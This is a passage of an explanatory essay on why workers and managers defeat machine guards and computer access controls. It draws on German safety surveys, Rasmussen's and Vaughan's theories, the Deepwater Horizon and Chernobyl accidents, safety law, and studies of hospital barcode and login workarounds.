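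The British workers complained that they could not see the work properly through the guards and that some got in the way of unusually shaped parts. Some workers thought the guards were there mainly to protect the manufacturer from legal claims. The researchers grouped the influences on workers as predisposing, enabling or reinforcing, which roughly means that they incline a person to defeat a guard, make it possible or reward it. Procter notes in *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* that the research was qualitative, and HSE warns that such a small study may not represent British industry. Still, the British and German researchers worked separately and heard similar complaints, which makes the complaints more credible.

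Someone used a home-made metal key to override the door interlock on a CNC machine, which then trapped a worker and broke the worker's ribs. SafeWork SA, the South Australian safety regulator, describes the case in *dangers of bypassing safety devices*. Its inspectors attended the worksite.

### Which jobs lead to defeat, and what workers gain

Each of the 940 respondents in the German study could pick the three kinds of work that most often lead people to defeat safeguards. They chose clearing faults at the machine 423 times, setting up 372 times, clearing faults in the flow of work 331 times and changing tools or retooling 279 times.

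Among the inspected cases, by contrast, workers had defeated safeguards for setting up in 101, for automatic running in 100, and for clearing faults at the machine in only 23. The real difference is probably smaller. DGUV points out that faults usually occur while a machine is running automatically, so two inspectors could have classified the same defeat differently.

Respondents also gave 1,605 reasons, in their own words, why people defeat safeguards. Of these, 43 per cent were about time: working faster (22 per cent), pressure of time or performance (14) and higher output (7). Convenience made up another 15 per cent and poor ergonomics 11. Ignoring, underestimating or not knowing the danger also came to about 11 per cent, so few respondents saw ignorance as the main problem.

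The operators' own answers in the case reports broadly agree. About a quarter said they gained speed and productivity, and another common reason was being able to watch the process. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly), the safeguards scored 2.6 for blocking the view of the work and 2.0 for slowing it down. So a faster door lock would not satisfy a machinist who wants to see whether the tool is cutting properly.

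In just over 9 per cent of cases, operators said the process required them to defeat the safeguard. Where workers had defeated a safeguard for automatic running or setting up, about 30 to 40 per cent of the machines had no safe way of doing that work. Operators of those machines, like the British shunters, could not do the job within the rules.

Only 68 answers included a figure for the time saved by defeating a safeguard. On average, clearing a fault would take 59 per cent longer with the safeguard working, according to DGUV. The answers ranged from no extra time to 600 per cent more, and a few very high ones raise the average.

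### The IFA survey of 2020 to 2022

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey across all industries by IFA, DGUV's institute for occupational safety. IFA kept the questionnaire to 16 questions so that people could finish it in under five minutes. It publicised the survey at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and through social media advertisements. Just under 70 per cent of the 839 respondents were safety professionals, either inside firms or advising them.

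Respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards temporarily on 17.2 per cent of machines and permanently on 10 per cent, which IFA added to get 27.2 per cent. The sum may be slightly too high, because a machine with one guard defeated permanently and another defeated temporarily could be counted twice.

The total was 39.6 per cent in wood and metal firms, compared with 22.4 per cent in the chemical industry and 23.6 per cent in firms dealing with energy, textiles, electrical goods and media products. It was 37.1 per cent in firms with fewer than 50 employees and 23.1 per cent in those with 250 or more.

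Movable guards, such as interlocked doors, were the worst affected, with 45.4 per cent of respondents saying that people defeated them frequently or permanently. The figure was 32.1 per cent for fixed guards, such as fences, and 14.9 per cent for devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls. These are percentages of respondents, not of guards. DGUV says light barriers and similar devices are defeated less because they get in the way less. That is plausible, because workers can see past a light barrier without opening anything.

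Respondents most often associated defeat with clearing faults (63.3 per cent), followed by setting up and adjusting (52.1) and repair (51.1). All three involve getting close to a machine that is not working normally, and often watching it move. Designers who think only about normal production can easily overlook these tasks.

In the survey, 25.7 per cent of respondents said that defeat had caused an accident in a firm they worked for or supervised, and another 27.1 per cent knew of at least a near accident. These figures show that many safety staff know of harm from defeat, but they are not accident rates. The question had no time limit, so respondents who had worked longer or advised more firms were more likely to have an accident to report, and two colleagues could have reported the same one.

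IFA also found that defeat was more common in firms whose managers tolerated it. Respondents' favourite remedy was "intelligent" safeguards, such as ones that can detect defeat.

### Why estimates from volunteers are weak evidence

People chose whether to answer the IFA survey, and that choice may depend on how much defeat they see. Suppose workers have defeated safeguards on 10 per cent of the machines in half of firms and on 30 per cent in the other half. If the firms have equal numbers of machines, the true figure is 20 per cent. Now suppose safety staff in the second half are more worried about the problem and so are three times as likely to answer. The survey average will be about (10 + 3 × 30) ÷ 4, or 25 per cent, and a larger sample will not bring it closer to 20.

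The 27.2 per cent figure could also be too low, because people who visit safety fairs may work for unusually careful firms. Without a random sample of firms for comparison, nobody can tell which bias is stronger.

The mix of firms also affects the overall figure. Large firms supplied 55.8 per cent of the respondents and small firms only 14 per cent. The published averages imply a figure of about 30 per cent for medium-sized firms. If each size group had supplied a third of the respondents, the same answers would therefore have produced an overall figure of about 30 per cent instead of 27.2 per cent.

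Safety staff may also miss some defeated safeguards, because an operator who can restore a safeguard in moments has little reason to leave it defeated when safety staff walk past. "Temporarily" is vague too, since a respondent could use it for a guard defeated for ten minutes a month or for half of every shift.

At least one statement in the survey report also looks wrong. DGUV writes that every respondent who found defeat at least sometimes acceptable, 18.6 per cent of the total, came from a small firm, but small firms supplied only 14 per cent of the respondents. This does not affect the headline figure, but it is a reason for some caution about the breakdowns.

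### Has defeat become less common?

In the later survey, 57.3 per cent of respondents thought that defeat had declined over the previous ten years, 18.5 per cent thought it had increased and the rest saw no change. The majority may be right, but the fall from 37 to 27.2 per cent between the two surveys is not good evidence of a decline.

The older figure counts safeguards and the other counts machines, but that difference alone does not explain the gap. If every machine had the same number of safeguards and 37 per cent of all safeguards were defeated, at least 37 per cent of machines would have a defeated safeguard. Converting the older figure to a share of machines would therefore leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

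The bigger problem is that the two surveys covered different industries. HVBG studied metalworking, whereas IFA included sectors with much lower estimates. The closest match in the IFA survey is the estimate for wood and metal firms, 39.6 per cent, which is slightly higher than HVBG's 37 per cent. That does not show an increase either, because the IFA group includes woodworking and the surveys had different kinds of respondents. HVBG's were inspectors and people on courses, whereas IFA's were mostly safety professionals who had answered a public appeal. The surveys therefore do not show whether the rate fell, rose or stayed the same.

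The question about trends avoids comparing two surveys, but it relies on respondents' memories. About 71 per cent of respondents had more than ten years' professional experience, and some will have moved to better firms in that time. A DGUV information sheet written after the new survey closed still describes the 2006 study as the only systematic investigation. To measure a trend, researchers would have to inspect comparable samples of machines at two different times, and no one seems to have done so.

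### IFA's matrix for the incentive to defeat

The incentive to defeat a safeguard is what a person gains in time, ease, output or visibility when it is out of action. IFA developed a matrix for assessing this incentive on a particular machine. It is meant for designers, buyers comparing machines and the firms that run them. DGUV's description of the matrix starts from the 2006 study's finding that people defeat safeguards because doing so gives them advantages in their work.

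The assessor works through the machine one task at a time:

1. List everything people do on the machine, including rare jobs such as changing a worn part.
2. For each task, note the operating mode it takes place in, such as automatic running or a slow setting mode.
3. Ask whether a worker can do the task in that mode with the safeguard working.
4. If so, judge how much easier, faster or more convenient the task would be with the safeguard out of action.

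In an information sheet on the app version of the matrix, DGUV explains that a "no" to certain questions in the third step points to an unsafe machine, even if defeating its safeguards brings little advantage. DGUV recommends that people familiar with operating the machine do the scoring, and notes that ISO 14119 also uses the method.

A simplified matrix for the saw might look like this. The entries are invented.

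| Task | Operating mode | Possible with the safeguard working? | Gain from defeat | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting standard pieces | Automatic | Yes | None | None |
| Clearing a jam | Automatic, interrupted | Yes | 70 seconds each time | High |
| Aligning the blade | Setting, slow speed | Yes | Slightly better view | Low |
| Watching the first cut in a new material | No suitable mode | No | The only way to see the cut | Redesign needed |

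An overall score for the saw would hide the incentive that jams create, because the operator spends most of the shift cutting standard pieces and has no reason to defeat a safeguard during that work. But if the jams lead him to leave a spare actuator in the switch, the saw is also unguarded during cutting, when the blade is at full speed. A paper from DGUV warns that a defeat made for rare tasks can become permanent. Workers had not restored the safeguard in 69 per cent of inspected cases, which suggests that this is common.

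The matrix's results depend on who fills it in. A designer who has never cleared a jam at the end of a shift may enter "low" where an operator would enter "high". The matrix also measures only the incentive to defeat a safeguard. A strong incentive on a slow, light machine may matter less than a weak one on a press that can crush a hand, so the firm still needs to assess the danger separately.

### An invented example: twenty jams a shift

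The jam in the second row shows why a worker can know that a safeguard protects him and still see no harm in ignoring it. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose the saw jams 20 times a shift. With the interlock working, the operator has to wait for the blade to stop, open the door, clear the waste, close the door and restart the machine. Defeating the interlock saves him 70 seconds per jam, or about 23 minutes a shift. Over 220 shifts a year he saves about 86 hours, more than ten eight-hour shifts.

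Suppose also that each jam he clears this way carries a one-in-a-million risk of injury that he would otherwise avoid. He clears 20 × 220 = 4,400 jams a year. His chance of at least one injury in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^4,400 ≈ 0.0044, or 0.44 per cent.

At that rate he would have to work for about 227 years, on average, before his first injury. Over a 40-year career his risk adds up to about 16 per cent, so roughly five in six operators who did this every working day would retire unhurt. The same habit looks different to someone responsible for more people:

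| Who is looking | Jams a year | Expected injuries a year | Average time between injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 4,400 | 0.0044 | 227 years |
| A workshop of 10 operators | 44,000 | 0.044 | 23 years |
| An insurer covering 500 operators | 2,200,000 | 2.2 | 5 to 6 months |

The insurer can expect about two injuries a year. The operator saves time twenty times a shift and will probably never see an injury, even to a workmate. His foreman may not see one either, since a workshop of ten would average one injury every 23 years.

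He also learns very little about the real risk from experience. If the risk per jam were one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, about 64 per cent of operators would still get through a year unhurt, and they could not tell from their own record which risk they faced. DGUV describes how "nothing has happened a thousand times" turns into "nothing ever happens", and an operator of this saw would have a thousand uneventful jams in less than three months.

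As expected, operators in the 2006 study rated the danger from the defeated safeguards lower than inspectors and safety specialists did, with an average of 2.53 compared with 4.23 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Of 178 operators, 121 gave a lower rating than the inspector did, and only 7 per cent of operators felt unsafe at the machine. The researchers assumed that the inspectors' rating was approximately correct, but inspectors investigate accidents and may overestimate how often they happen.

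Some of the answers attributed to operators came from inspectors, because an inspector who could not question the operator could fill in what he thought the operator would say. Inspectors were the main source for 96 of the 202 forms in that part of the questionnaire, and operators for 70. According to DGUV, the danger ratings attributed to operators did not differ significantly between forms completed with and without the firm's employees, so the gap probably does not just reflect the inspectors' view of operators.

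The operator may still be acting rationally. In the example, a million quick clearances save about 19,400 hours, or about eleven years of one person's working time, and cause one injury. Whether that is a bad trade depends on whether the injury is a bruise or a lost hand, and on whether the risk really is one in a million. The operator cannot work out that risk from his own experience, and the person who gets hurt may be someone else. Operators told their colleagues about the defeat in only 34 per cent of the German cases, and in 5 per cent the operator did not know that the machine had a defeated safeguard.

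## Why do employers tolerate or order the defeat of safeguards?

Workers who defeat safeguards usually save their employers time too, and managers often know about the defeat. In IFA's 2020 to 2022 survey, 50.7 per cent of respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. Only 16.9 per cent could definitely say that no superior had known.

In the hypothetical saw example, a foreman gains about 860 hours of work a year if ten operators defeat the interlock, and may never see an injury. DGUV observes that production targets often take priority when they conflict with safety.

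### Does a tolerant manager cause more defeat?

DGUV counts a superior's knowledge of defeat as tolerance, although some superiors who knew may have stopped it. In firms that tolerated defeat, respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 33 per cent of machines, compared with 22.9 per cent in firms that did not. The estimates for permanent defeat were 10.9 and 5.7 per cent.

DGUV also gives a higher "accident rate" where managers tolerated the defeat of safeguards (36.8 per cent) than where they did not (17.9 per cent). Like the survey's other accident figures, these seem to be shares of respondents who knew of an accident, not true accident rates.

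DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* calls the link between tolerance, defeat and accidents statistically significant. This makes chance an unlikely explanation but leaves several others. One is that managers have more opportunities to notice defeat where there is more of it. If a superior has a 5 per cent chance of noticing any one defeated safeguard, he has about a 40 per cent chance of noticing at least one in a firm with 10 of them, and about a 79 per cent chance in a firm with 30. The second firm would look more tolerant even if its managers were just as strict. An accident also brings a defeated safeguard to a manager's attention, which would link tolerance to accidents whatever the manager thought of defeat beforehand.

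Company size probably explains only a little of the ten-point gap in defeat between respondents who knew that a superior was aware of it and everyone else. Small firms had more defeat, and their managers were more likely to know of it (59.1 per cent of respondents, against 45 per cent in large firms). But if defeat depended on company size alone, the gap would be about one percentage point, based on the published averages, and still under five if every respondent in the comparison group came from a large firm. Differences between industries might explain more, but DGUV does not publish tolerance by industry.

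I think managers' attitudes make a difference, because managers control things that affect defeat directly. Firms that tolerated defeat also dealt with the subject far less often in training and when buying machines. In the survey, 66.9 per cent of respondents chose a clear commitment by management as a way to prevent defeat. But the survey cannot show how much defeat would fall if a tolerant manager became strict.

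### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation of why whole organisations move towards danger without anyone deciding to. He described everyday work as movement within a space with three boundaries. The firm fails economically if it crosses the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, and crossing it may cause an accident.

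Instructions never settle every detail of a job, so workers try out small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. These variations come to drift in one direction because management pushes for lower cost and workers look for less effort. Together, the two pressures move people away from the boundaries of economic failure and unacceptable workload, and so towards the boundary of safe performance.

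Workers may get no warning as they approach the limit of safe operation. Dangerous plants usually have several layers of protection, so defeating one has no visible effect while the others work. The safety of one worker's shortcut depends on what other people have done to the remaining layers, which the worker often cannot see. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers reduced its stability, and separate decisions about berths, schedules and crew work made the docking procedure unsafe. Each decision-maker was dealing with their own part of the business.

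Rasmussen concluded that removing the immediate cause of such an accident would probably only have delayed it, because some other ordinary variation would have set it off later. He also doubted two common remedies. People tend to use up a wider safety margin by working closer to the new limit, and a safety campaign helps only while it keeps up the pressure. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it.

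### Vaughan's normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. By design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. When engineers found damage after earlier flights, they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. They used that judgement as the starting point for the next flight, so further damage seemed only a small departure from what they had already accepted.

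Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers largely followed NASA's procedures, but the group's idea of a normal flight had changed. She rejected the popular view that they had knowingly broken the rules and gambled with the crew's lives. The people involved were comparing the damage with the previous flight rather than with the original design, so they did not see the serious departure that an outsider would have seen.

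Rasmussen's explanation depends mainly on pressure, and Vaughan's on precedent, although she also wrote about the pressure of NASA's launch schedule. They lead to different expectations:

| | If Rasmussen is right | If Vaughan is right |
|---|---|---|
| Where defeat grows | Where it saves the most money or effort | Where earlier defeats passed without harm and people accepted them |
| If the pressure eases | The drift should slow or stop | The practice should continue, because it seems normal |
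| How people treat it | Openly or secretly, depending on who might object | Openly, often with paperwork |
| A newcomer who objects | Gets in the way of the work | Seems not to understand how things are done |
| Likely remedy | Make the limit visible | Have outsiders compare practice with the original standard |

The explanations can both be true, since pressure may start a practice and precedent may keep it going. They are hard to refute from accident reports alone, because an investigator can find some pressure and precedent in almost any organisation.

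### Deepwater Horizon: what the crew had switched off

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. Transocean owned and ran the rig. Official investigators found that two kinds of protection had been defeated, which news reports have sometimes treated as one.

The first was in the gas and fire alarms. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) cites testimony from Michael Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, that the crew routinely set some detectors to "inhibited". An inhibited detector still reported gas to the control panel but did not sound an alarm. The Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010) quotes Williams explaining that nobody, from the offshore installation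 manager down, wanted false alarms waking people at 3 a.m. That manager was in charge of the rig while it was connected to the well. Williams said he had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion.

The second was an interlock in the drill shack, the cabin from which the crew controlled drilling. The shack contained a control panel for the blowout preventer, the equipment meant to seal the well in an emergency. Air pressure was kept higher inside the panel than outside so that gas could not leak in and meet a spark. If the pressure fell, the interlock cut the electricity. Opening the panel's doors also cut it, and the crew then had to clear and restart the panel, so they left the interlock in bypass.

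A witness told the Coast Guard's inquiry he had heard that the safeguard had "been in bypass for five years" and that Transocean's whole fleet operated the same way. Fox News identified the witness as Williams and reported that a supervisor had reprimanded him for interfering with the bypass.

The apparent reasons were sleep and convenience. No one needed to order workers to defeat the safeguard each time because that was already the usual arrangement, and the Coast Guard found that Transocean had allowed it.

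Much of this depends on the account of one man, who had sued Transocean nine days after the explosion. Transocean disputed his account and, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, released part of an April inspection report that found no gas detectors inhibited except those being serviced. Both his account and the report could be true if the crew inhibited detectors mainly at night, but nobody can check the settings because the rig sank.

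gCaptain's *Critical Alarms*, from a news site for mariners, defends the practice. Two people were on watch on the bridge and others were monitoring alarms elsewhere, so an inhibited alarm still reached someone, and waking everyone for false alarms teaches them to ignore real ones. That is a reasonable argument for filtering alarms. It is weaker as a defence of this rig, because the people on watch also needed to know what to do when an alarm was real.

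### Did the defeated protections matter?

The inhibited detectors did not cause the blowout, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) traced to a failed cement barrier. Oil and gas then flowed for almost an hour before anyone noticed. The inhibited detectors probably didn't prevent the bridge from learning about the gas either, because the officer on watch knew of several gas alarms before the first explosion. She did not shut down the engines or warn the engine control room, and nobody had trained her to do so.

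The gas detectors in the engine-room air inlets were not set to stop the engines automatically. The system was set up to rely on a person, and the international code for drilling rigs did not require an automatic stop, so no safeguard had been defeated. There was also an argument for leaving the decision to a person, because the engines kept the rig in position above the well, and stopping them could have let it drift and damage the connection.

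The bypassed interlock might have mattered more. The Coast Guard thought that gas could have entered the drill shack as people went in and out, and reached live equipment in the panel. The first explosion was on the drill floor, where the shack stood, but investigators could not identify the ignition source. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* (2011) complained that many of the Coast Guard's findings concerned what might have happened, which is true of this one.

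The bypass fits Vaughan's explanation well. It had lasted for years, people talked about it openly, and a supervisor treated the man who questioned it as the problem. Unlike in her Challenger study, though, there is no sign that anyone had analysed the risk and approved it. Rasmussen's explanation better explains how the bypass began, since it saved the crew a restart whenever someone opened the panel. The Washington Post's *Poor Safety Practices Exacerbated BP Disaster, Coast Guard Says* (2011) quotes descriptions of Transocean's culture that match his two pressures almost exactly: "running it until it breaks" for cost, and "only if it's convenient" for effort.

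Outside inspectors did not correct the drift. The rig had valid safety certificates, and the Coast Guard had found no safety concerns in its own limited examinations in 2008 and 2009. On the day of the explosion, executives from BP and Transocean were aboard to congratulate the crew on its safety record.

### Chernobyl: the first verdict and the second

Reason's view that the Chernobyl operators had deliberately disabled their safety systems was also the official view in 1986. The *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1 and written by a group of advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, accepted that the operators' violations were a major cause. It was based largely on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna that August.

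Six years later, the group revised its conclusions in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7. INSAG-7 differs from INSAG-1 on all three protections that the earlier report had described as disabled.

| Protection | View in 1986 | View in 1992 | Effect on the accident, as judged in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Blocking it broke the rules | The rules allowed it with the Chief Engineer's approval, which he had given | None |
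| Automatic shutdown when both turbines stopped | It would have saved the reactor | The rules allowed operators to disable it, and required this at low power | Leaving it on might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
| Automatic shutdown at low water level in the steam drums | Operators had disabled it | Unclear | None, because a second level of protection still worked |

INSAG-7 is inconsistent about the steam drums. It states in one passage that the operators failed to reset the trip level and were technically in breach of a procedure, and in another that disabling the trip would have been allowed but never happened.

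The best-known safeguard defeats at Chernobyl were mostly overrides, though not good ones. The plant ran at half power for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling blocked, which was not part of the planned test. INSAG concluded that disabling reactor protection was treated "rather lightly" both in the procedures and by the operators.

According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, the managers also sent the plant's plan to the government regulator in January 1986 and took the lack of a reply as permission. IChemE nevertheless describes the disabling of the safety systems as "extraordinary violations", which is hard to reconcile with INSAG-7.

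The operators did break some rules. They let the operating reactivity margin, roughly how many control rods' worth of braking power remained in the core, fall below its permitted minimum. They also ran some pumps above the prescribed flow rate. When they could not reach the planned power of 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot and ran it at 200. INSAG-7 found that no rule had forbidden running below 700 megawatts, contrary to what INSAG-1 had reported.

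### How the blame moved to the design

The verdict changed mainly because of a flaw in the emergency shutdown. Operators stop a reactor by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. At Chernobyl, each rod had a length of graphite attached below it. When a rod started from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction briefly sped up in the lower part of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

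Almost all the rods were at or near the top that night. INSAG-7 says that inserting them was probably a decisive factor in the explosion, but leaves open what started the power surge. If so, the operators made the accident worse by using a safeguard as its designers intended.

Engineers discovered the effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes but did not make them, apparently because people thought the conditions needed to produce it would never arise. The Soviet experts did not mention the flaw in Vienna in 1986, and first acknowledged it at a conference the next year. They had not blamed the staff alone, however. Even before the Vienna meeting, they admitted other weaknesses in the design, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*.

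Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputed parts of INSAG-7, including its account of how the cooling water behaved, in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995). He knew the plant well, but he also had a personal interest in blaming the design.

Rasmussen listed Chernobyl among accidents caused by drift under cost pressure "in an aggressive, competitive environment", which is a poor description of a Soviet state power station. But INSAG found that the regulator was too weak to resist pressure for production, so his model may still apply if output targets can have the same effect as competition. His point about visible boundaries fits Chernobyl better. The computer that calculated the reactivity margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. INSAG thought that the operators probably did not know the margin during the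 critical part of the test. They also didn't know that a low margin made the reactor unstable, because they had learned to treat the margin as a matter of controlling how power was spread through the core.

Vaughan's explanation fits the designers better than the operators. The designers had warnings from an accident at Leningrad in 1975 and later from Ignalina, but they kept treating the reactor as acceptable. The operators improvised the changes to the test in a single night, without a long series of similar changes that had passed uneventfully.

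The two disasters are a poor test of the theories because we already know they ended badly. If Transocean's whole fleet ran with the same interlock bypassed, most of its rigs did so without exploding. A better test would compare firms under different pressures before any accident happened.

### Are individuals still responsible?

Explanations based on pressure and precedent can seem to excuse everyone, since the operator was following his foreman, the foreman had a target, and the manager who set the target had competitors. The opposing view is that people still make choices, and INSAG kept a version of this view even after shifting most of its criticism to the design. It called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged" and criticized their deliberate, unapproved changes to the test most harshly.

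Williams's testimony, if accurate, also supports this view, because he worked under the same pressures as his colleagues and still objected. In the IFA survey, 48.8 per cent of respondents wanted managers to take tougher action over the defeat of safeguards.

Rasmussen argued that breaking a rule is poor evidence of blame. Workers rarely follow instructions exactly, which is why "working to rule" is a form of strike. After almost any accident, investigators can therefore find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone normally did, and punish that person for it.

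This is a good argument against blaming whoever was nearest, but someone may still be to blame. It seems fairer to ask whether the person knew about the danger, had a safe way to do the job, and could have refused without suffering for it. The Chernobyl operators did not know about the danger from the control rods, but they did know that the reactor was not in the state the test required. By these criteria, managers are usually more to blame, because they can change the target, buy a better machine or stop the work.

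### What the law requires of each side

Safety law generally places the main duty on the employer, but workers still have duties of their own. According to DGUV, firms that make or operate machinery must by law ensure that it is safe. DGUV also considers a machine unsafe if people have a strong incentive to defeat its safeguards, and says that firms must not operate it. On that reading, an employer could be at fault even if no one has tampered with the interlock.

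In the United States, the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which Rasmussen quotes, requires employers to provide a workplace "free from recognised hazards" likely to cause death or serious harm. The clause leaves the method to the employer. A manager who knows that operators have taped over a switch will find it hard to argue that the hazard was not recognised. The Act also requires employees to follow safety rules that apply to their own conduct, but the government fines only employers for breaches.

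British law is stricter with individuals. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employees to take reasonable care of themselves and others, and makes it an offence for anyone to intentionally or recklessly interfere with safety equipment. Directors and managers can also be guilty if their company commits an offence with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. A manager who knowingly ignores a defeated guard may therefore be personally liable.

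The European Union's framework directive of 1989 prohibits workers from arbitrarily disconnecting, changing or removing safety devices. Workers' duties under the directive do not reduce the employer's responsibility, so an employer cannot escape liability just by showing that a worker broke the rule.

Courts can also divide fault between companies. In *In re Oil Spill by the Oil Rig "Deepwater Horizon"*, a US federal court attributed 67 per cent of the fault for the blowout, explosion and spill to two BP companies and 30 per cent to Transocean. Those shares cover the whole disaster, not just the bypassed alarms.

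## Why do hospital and office staff work around computer access controls?

Nurses and doctors work around computer safeguards for many of the same reasons that machine operators defeat interlocks, but the person most at risk is usually a patient. An office worker who shares a password endangers the employer's data and sometimes customers' data. In both settings, the safeguard takes a little time, often many times a day, while the harm it prevents is rare.

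### How a barcode check on medicines should work

Many hospitals use barcodes to check that a nurse is giving the right drug to the right patient, in the right dose, by the right route and at the right time. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, describe seven steps:

1. Scan a staff badge to open the system.
2. Collect the medicines from the supply area.
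3. Compare their labels with the patient's electronic medication record.
4. Scan the barcode on each medicine.
5. Scan the barcode on the patient's wristband.
6. Give the medicine.
7. Record that the patient has had it.

If the medicine does not match the order or the patient, the computer gives a warning. The nurse can then correct the mistake, or override the warning and enter a reason, which the system logs. This override is authorised, so it does not count as defeating the control.

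The check has the same weakness as a door interlock, because the scanner responds to a barcode and not to the patient wearing it.

### Fifteen workarounds and 31 causes

Koppel and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give medicines at two of them, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in one hospital's formal analysis of what could go wrong, and read a month of override logs from four hospitals. They used several methods because people do not readily talk about medication errors.

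They found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff skipped a step, such as scanning the wristband. In another, they recorded a medicine as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they changed or added a step. For example, some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts or their own belts, and scanned those. The computer then recorded a correct match even if the nurse was about to treat the wrong patient.

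The researchers traced the workarounds to 31 probable causes. For example, patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, and some medicine barcodes would not scan because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan them. Some computer carts were too big for patients' rooms, so nurses took the scanner inside and could not see warnings on the screen in the corridor. Staff also muted alarms to avoid disturbing patients.

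None of the workarounds was malicious. Most causes contributed to several of them, and one cause, slow or difficult scanning, was linked to 14 of the 15 types. Fixing only one problem, such as failing batteries, would therefore leave nurses with many other reasons to avoid the scanner.

### What the override rates measure

In December 2005, nurses at the four hospitals overrode the check for 10.3 per cent of the medicines they gave (31,772 of 307,698). They overrode the patient check on 4.2 per cent of occasions (6,035 of 142,203). These were the most common reasons in the log:

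| Recorded reason | Medicine overrides | Patient overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Would not scan, cause not given | 24,620 | 318 |
| No readable barcode on the medicine | 5,062 | – |
| No readable wristband | – | 3,631 |
| Flat battery or other equipment failure | 575 | 1,334 |
| Unusual barcode procedure, such as patient's own medicine | 1,385 | 8 |
| Only a partial dose or different form available | 1,098 | – |
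| Patient in isolation, off the unit or similar | 259 | 703 |

The researchers seem to have counted some overrides under more than one reason, because the full list adds up to more than the totals.

Koppel and colleagues warn against reading the 10.3 per cent override rate as the rate of workarounds. Some overrides follow the official procedure, such as when a label is torn, and some workarounds, such as scanning a copied wristband, leave no override in the log. The true rate of workarounds could therefore be higher or lower. For about three-quarters of the medicine overrides, the reason given is that the barcode would not scan. This is the least informative reason, because nurses might choose it when the scanner is broken or when they have not tried very hard to scan.

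The barcode check seems to catch mistakes. In a later year at the same four hospitals, staff changed what they were doing after 23,828 warnings, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans of a medicine or patient. Some of those mistakes might have been harmless, and the researchers did not measure whether any workaround injured a patient. The nurses also knew that someone was watching them, which probably made them follow the rules more closely than usual.

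### Shared logins and defeated log-offs

A hospital computer has to identify its user and stop the next person from using the same session. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes staff defeating both controls. Entire hospital units shared one password for a medical device and taped it to the device. One software vendor handed out monitor stickers with space for users to write their username and password.

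Staff also kept sessions open. At one hospital, they covered the sensors meant to detect when a user had walked away. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing a key on everyone's keyboard so the computers wouldn't log off.

One doctor's dictation system logged him off after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging back in, which means nearly 90 logins. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) recommend an inactivity limit of up to 15 minutes, even at the highest of three security levels. A computer that visitors walk past may need a shorter limit, but one in a private office probably does not.

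Access rules can also fail to keep up with changes in people's work. Trainee doctors change departments every 30 days and, unless the hospital has a procedure for emergency access, may lose access to a former patient's records just when a colleague asks about that patient. Nurses keep a private page of notes alongside the electronic record, much as office staff may use AI tools that their employer has not approved.

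Some of these shortcuts are dangerous. Doctors have ordered medicines for the wrong patient because someone had left another patient's record open, and a hospital technician used a doctor's PIN to create fake reports. But badly designed safeguards can be dangerous too. Clinicians using one record system could not finish until they ordered a blood thinner for certain patients, even those already taking one. They ordered a second dose, logged out, and logged back in to cancel it. A patient who received the second dose could have died.

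The evidence is broad but informal. The researchers interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, spoke to 19 security and IT specialists, and collected stories from online medical discussion lists. They did not count how often each workaround happened, so their claim that workarounds are "the norm, rather than the exception" is a judgement, and the most memorable examples may be unusual. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* (2025) recounts similar behaviour from an earlier study of two small Swedish hospitals, where staff wrote passwords on paper above their computers and all used one open session to register patients.

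### Careless users or unusable rules?

Security departments used to blame this sort of behaviour on careless users. Adams and Sasse (1999) argued in *Users Are Not the Enemy* that unusable rules caused much of it. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half from employees of a technology company, and then interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm.

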